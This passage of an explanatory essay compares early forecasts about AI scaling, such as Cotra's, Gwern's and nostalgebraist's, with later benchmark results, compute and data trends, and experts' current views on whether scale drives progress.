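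Closing a hundred-billion-fold gap takes 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to the higher rows of the table.

Cotra had based the rate for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly. But even the study's rate, about 68% a year, would have been far too low. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Nostalgebraist had also noticed the weakness, but mentioned it only in passing while making a different complaint, that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper.

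Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had also objected that 2050 was too late. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thought that either existing methods would succeed sooner or somebody would invent better ones first. He was right about the direction of the error, but he had mainly expected a new paradigm to make the forecast wrong, and so far progress has come from the kind of system that Cotra was modelling.

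The analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model and got 2030 for the arrival of transformative AI. That date agrees with many current forecasts, but the agreement does not confirm the model, because nobody will know whether $3\times10^{34}$ operations was a good estimate until transformative AI arrives. It could arrive well before or after that point.

Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying in November that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needs better evidence. METR's latest report covered how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but Anthropic had redacted the most important data.

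### Predictions from 2021 and 2022

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) reviewed the scaling hypothesis two years after GPT-3 and made predictions for 2023 and 2024, and Gwern later added notes on how they had turned out. One prediction was that techniques based on written reasoning would keep bringing large gains, and Gwern noted in 2025 that the gains still had not ended. Gwern also wondered whether automated theorem proving was about to improve abruptly, since it could combine language models, written reasoning and search. Gwern identified the right methods several years early, though only as one of several possible surprises and not as a firm prediction.

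The worst error was Gwern's expectation that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and its popularity pushed rival companies to offer that access. Gwern had also predicted that continual learning would "just" happen when developers kept training large models on new data. By 2025 Gwern still thought the research supported this, but nobody was using continual learning in practice.

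The sceptical essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022) argues that Transformers work by filling in gaps between examples they have seen, so they cannot find rules that hold beyond those examples. For instance, a network trained on part of the curve $y = x^2$ won't continue it correctly outside that part. The essay expresses doubt that a future GPT could read about pendulums and work out, as Galileo did, that the period depends on length but not on weight. It also predicts that another architecture will soon overtake the Transformer, and calls the economic value of very large models overhyped.

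The prediction about architecture has failed so far. The remark about economic value concerned early 2022, when it was easier to defend, but it did not hold up well in the years that followed. The claim about rules is harder to judge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that the limit it describes does not apply to today's models, though these models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as on examples of text.

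The same difficulty affects nostalgebraist's 2021 forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". Models did become highly impactful, and they handle many routine language tasks, but they did not stay banal. Abstract reasoning, which nostalgebraist expected to remain one of their weaker skills, became one of their most impressive. But developers have since added part of the critic that nostalgebraist thought a text predictor lacked, by rewarding correct answers and connecting models to proof checkers. So nostalgebraist was wrong about what models would be able to do, but may have been partly right about what prediction alone lacked.

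Gwern expected scaled-up models to learn to reason, and they did. He argued that predicting text well enough would force a model to think, but the models that solved the famous problems relied on much more than text prediction. Their success therefore supports his conclusion more strongly than his argument.

### Forecasters who had seen more

People who made forecasts in 2025 had five more years of evidence, and many still underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress.

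| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

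Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd attributes much of his own error to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

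Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI did so less than two years later. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) found that most median predictions for the end of 2025 were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median was 20 points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters were more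 likely to underestimate AI's progress on tests with clear answers than its effect on the economy.

### How much work models can do

None of the 2020 forecasts used today's closest measures of general ability, which test whether a model can do a person's work. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and their answers can be checked.

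The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The same month, Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own staff's work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Still, graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

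A model can score 82% and still fail every job, because an employee has to get the whole job right. A report with one serious mistake might earn most of the marks and still be unusable. The tests also differ in who judges the work and what counts as good enough, so a model's percentage on one is a poor guide to its score on another.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that time horizons like METR's greatly overstate what models can do in real jobs. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark, so they favour well-defined problems over the messier ones common in real work. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks. The time horizon for OpenAI's internal work, measured at an 80% success rate, also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

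OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, while METR's longest horizon, at about the same success rate, is more than a day of continuous work. This gap supports the point about level, but it does not measure METR's error because the tasks are different. OpenAI's rate had doubled in seven months, so performance on this less tidy work was also improving quickly.

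## How much of the progress since GPT-3 came from scale?

Models can now do many things that GPT-3 could not, but developers changed much more than model size. Whether this progress supports the believers in scaling depends on what they meant by "scaling will work", a phrase people have used for at least three different claims.

In the text-only version, which is the narrowest, a Transformer trained only to predict text will become generally intelligent if it is large enough and has enough text. The same-recipe version allows more varied data and more kinds of training, such as rewards for correct answers, as long as the core is still one large network that improves with computing power. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis fits this version because it was never limited to text. In the new-ideas version, scale is necessary, but so are algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. This is Gwern's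 weak hypothesis, and Byrnes holds something close to it.

The same result can be stronger evidence for one version than for another. The large gains in mathematics that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made through reinforcement learning support the same-recipe version. They give little support to the text-only version, except that the method needed a pretrained model that already got some answers right. Anyone who considers this kind of training a new idea can also count the gains as evidence for the new-ideas version.

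### How much computing has grown

GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$, Epoch AI estimates, or 1,600 times as many.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more computation to train. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. If these were Nvidia's GB200 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be around $10^{27}$ operations, some 3,000 times GPT-3's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to use 400,000 chips.

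Much of the extra computing went into training on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and datasets about 2.5-fold. Computation is proportional to model size times data, so the number of parameters used for each token has about doubled each year. This is roughly in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 recommendation to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

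Training compute grew much more slowly among the best models than among the largest. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. In that period o1 and o3 were released and models improved greatly at mathematics and programming, so larger training runs cannot explain most of that improvement.

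### What better methods and better text added

Researchers usually measure improvements other than scale by how much computing they save. A method that needs only a third of the computing to reach the same performance has the same effect as tripling the amount available. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed for a given level of text prediction halved every eight or nine months. Even so, it attributed 60 to 95% of recent gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms.

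Their estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

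Their proposed explanation is that some inventions save proportionally more computing as models grow. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, their curves imply that the Transformer reduces the computing needed 352-fold. Dividing the budget better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, multiplies that saving by 3.7, and everything else they could account for multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold.

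GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the switch to that design doesn't count toward progress since then. The remaining factors multiply to less than 10, and some of those inventions also predate GPT-3. By this account, better pretraining methods contributed far less than extra computing did between 2020 and 2023. Gwern guessed that older networks would also have worked, given more computing. If they needed 350 times as much, and that multiple still rises with scale, the project was affordable only with Transformers.

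The extrapolation is the weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. They also did not vary the training text, which may matter more than anything they tested. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement left after accounting for computing, because most of it comes from better data.

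*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and Han (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), supports this with an experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text saved a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 methods with the 2025 methods saved a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newer ones draw on the whole web and use trained filters to choose the most useful pages.

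Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or within memory limits, a benefit that experiments with small models cannot show. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good.

The estimates differ widely. The last column below shows the share of the total improvement due to computing under each estimate, assuming that computing grows fivefold a year and the two kinds of gain multiply.

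| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Share left to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and text, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most efficient models, many benchmarks | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 42% |
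| *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Everything, including training after pretraining | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 41% |

The ninefold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes from comparing models' benchmark scores, training computation and release dates. The tenfold figure is a best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which calls the evidence behind all such numbers shoddy. Newer models are usually also larger, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute the effect of size to newer methods, or the reverse.

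Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, avoids part of this problem. The two models used about the same amount of training computation, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a set of exam questions. From this gap, Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of two to five each year, which compounds to between 30-fold and a few thousandfold over five years. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better methods, better training text or practice on exam questions.

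Such calculations support the same-recipe version over the text-only version, because much of the improvement came from things other than size. They are weaker evidence about how many new ideas were needed. If most of the gains in method depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a few good ideas plus a lot of computing would look the same in the data as a steady stream of inventions.

### GPT-4.5, the closest thing to a test

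Nobody has published a clean test of the text-only version at the largest scale. The closest thing to one is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and did not write out a chain of thought before answering. In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed it at the "next order of magnitude" and said it matched what the company expected at that point.

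OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered directly, and with o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
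| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so extra pretraining was still improving results. Its largest advantage over o3-mini was in factual knowledge, as expected of a model that was trained on more text and could store more. Its mathematics score was four times GPT-4o's without any written reasoning, which counts against the idea that larger models only learn more facts. But o3-mini, which OpenAI marketed as a small and cheap model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics.

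The table also shows that the benefit of scale depends on the task, so no single number can express it. Training a model to reason raised scores on competition mathematics by more than all the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did, but o3-mini, the reasoning model, did worst of the three on factual questions.

GPT-4.5 had a lukewarm reception. Sam Altman wrote that it "won't crush benchmarks", though he found it more thoughtful to talk to, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's only 57 to 63% of the time. It was also so expensive to run that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. GPT-4.5 is an imperfect test of scale because OpenAI also changed the design and the later training, and used data from smaller models, so size does not account for all the gains. On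 the other hand, GPT-4o was more advanced than the original GPT-4, so the gains look smaller than they would in a comparison with GPT-4.

Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much computing as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains the change with rough costs. Pretraining GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million, and the training afterwards $2 million. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could reach similar performance. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required experiments that OpenAI, competing with Anthropic, did not have time to run.

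Many people took GPT-5 to mean that scaling was over. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that much of the industry disagreed, including OpenAI's former research chief Bob McGrew. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more computing power than GPT-4.5, and the reported size of Astra's training run suggests that it did.

Larger pretraining runs had returned by April 2026. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes two new, larger models, Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called "a new pre-train". *Over eight months of progress in two* finds that Mythos was well ahead of the previous trend in capabilities and suggests its larger size as a possible reason. It found no reliable estimate of the computing involved, and it warns that Anthropic may tune its models more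 closely to its internal tests.

The longer record is consistent with the GPT-4.5 table. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

### Running out of text

The text-only version is limited by the supply of human-written text, which buying more chips does not increase. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. GPT-3 was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens in 2020. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year from that size, they would pass 300 trillion tokens in about seven and a half years.

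*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic extends the scaling curves and finds that a model able to write a scientific paper would need $10^{35}$ operations and about 100,000 times more text than exists. The believer replies that models will make their own data. In this account, once a model solves a hard problem one time in 100, a developer can reward that success until it happens 10 times in 100, then 90, and then move on to harder problems.

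Developers did roughly what the believer described. Models produced proofs of famous open problems in 2026, when the largest known training run was 200 million times smaller than the sceptic's estimate. The sceptic may still have read the curves correctly, because the estimate was for a model trained on text alone and developers trained theirs differently. The sceptic also argued that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already put there. That fits some early results, but it is much harder to maintain about proofs that no person had found.

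Synthetic data is text that models write for other models to learn from. In one form, distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for a good model, but a model that only imitates another is unlikely to surpass it. Surpassing it requires a way to separate good output from bad, such as a proof checker or a test that a program must pass. Tasks without such a check still depend on human work, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments.

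Patel thinks this spending reveals a weakness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes an industry that builds exercises to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If models were close to learning as people do, he argues, developers would not need to train them on each skill beforehand. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) adds that it is unclear whether models have become much better at learning from little data or whether developers have mostly given them far more and better data.

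One reply is that a developer needs to teach a model each skill only once, and can then run millions of copies. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that a shortage of such data would slow rapid progress but not prevent it. Patel's point is a stronger argument against calling such a system generally intelligent than against expecting it to do a lot of work. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and by that definition a model that needs purpose-built training for each skill is still not very intelligent.

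### What changed inside the models

Today's leading models are still Transformers or close variants, but they differ from GPT-3 in ways that both sides of the 2020 debate can cite as support for their views.

| Change since 2020 | Who had asked for it or expected it |
|---|---|
| Much longer inputs | Gwern listed the short input among GPT-3's faults |
| Training on images, sound and video | Gwern and Brown and colleagues suggested it; Bender and Koller said text alone could not teach meaning |
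| Reasoning in writing before answering | Commenters on Byrnes's essay; Gwern, in 2022, expected large gains from it |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | Gwern and Brown and colleagues; it supplies part of the critic that nostalgebraist thought was missing |
| Tools, such as web browsers, programs and proof checkers | Leo Gao described a model that issues commands to a computer; Marcus wanted explicit symbol manipulation |
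| Mixtures of experts | Gwern doubted in 2022 that the usual design was right |

A mixture of experts replaces the single feedforward network in a layer with many smaller ones, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store more without using more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 671 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as GPT-3, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Gwern's doubts were partly right. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern observed that the designs that succeeded use many small experts and hardly resemble those of 2021. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the technique saves about a factor of two in compute, which is a modest improvement.

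Gwern also predicted in 2022 that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest Transformer that uses all its parameters on every token. PaLM is still the largest such model with a published size. The meaning of "scaling" has changed since the GPT-3 paper, which compared eight models that differed mainly in their number of parameters.

Most of the changes in the table extend what a large Transformer learns from or what it can use, and Gwern had named several of them in advance. That fits the same-recipe version well. Marcus can point out that a model manipulates symbols when it writes and runs a program, although it does so outside the network and developers did not have to build rules into the model. The changes that would most clearly favour the new-ideas version have not happened. Developers have not adopted an architecture like LeCun's, nobody has found the brain-like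 learning algorithm that Byrnes expects, and leading models still do not learn permanently from each day's work.

### Where people stand now

Some of the best-known advocates of scale now put more emphasis on new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, did as much as anybody to make the case for scale. He left the company in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that research ideas drove progress from 2012 until 2020, that scaling then took over for about five years, and that the field is returning to research in 2026. In the interview, he also told Patel that models generalise far worse than people, and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform them.

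Rich Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel, calling language models a dead end, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so they have no goal and get no feedback from the world when they are wrong. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly addresses this objection, because the model gets feedback when a proof is wrong, but the learning stops when the developer releases the model.

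Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, has changed his view least. According to Patel, Amodei guessed in 2023 that data would not be a blocker, and so far it has not been. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that can keep improving. He thought reinforcement learning followed the same pattern as pretraining. His position is almost exactly the same-recipe version. Amodei knows Anthropic's unpublished results, but he also runs a company that depends on investors sharing his view.

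Researchers outside the laboratories were more doubtful, at least in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large professional society, published a survey of 475 people, many of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers depended on what they meant by "current approaches". Someone thinking of GPT-4 would have been judging the text-only version of the claim, and someone thinking of o1 the same-recipe version. They also answered before models began to solve famous open problems.

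Some people now say that the question is out of date. Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, as Infobae reports, though Nvidia profits from larger training runs and his claim depends on a loose definition of AGI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a program can check and open-ended ones. If that gap persists, extra computing will keep bringing the fastest gains on tasks where developers can score the answers, and progress on open-ended tasks may depend on finding another way to judge the results.
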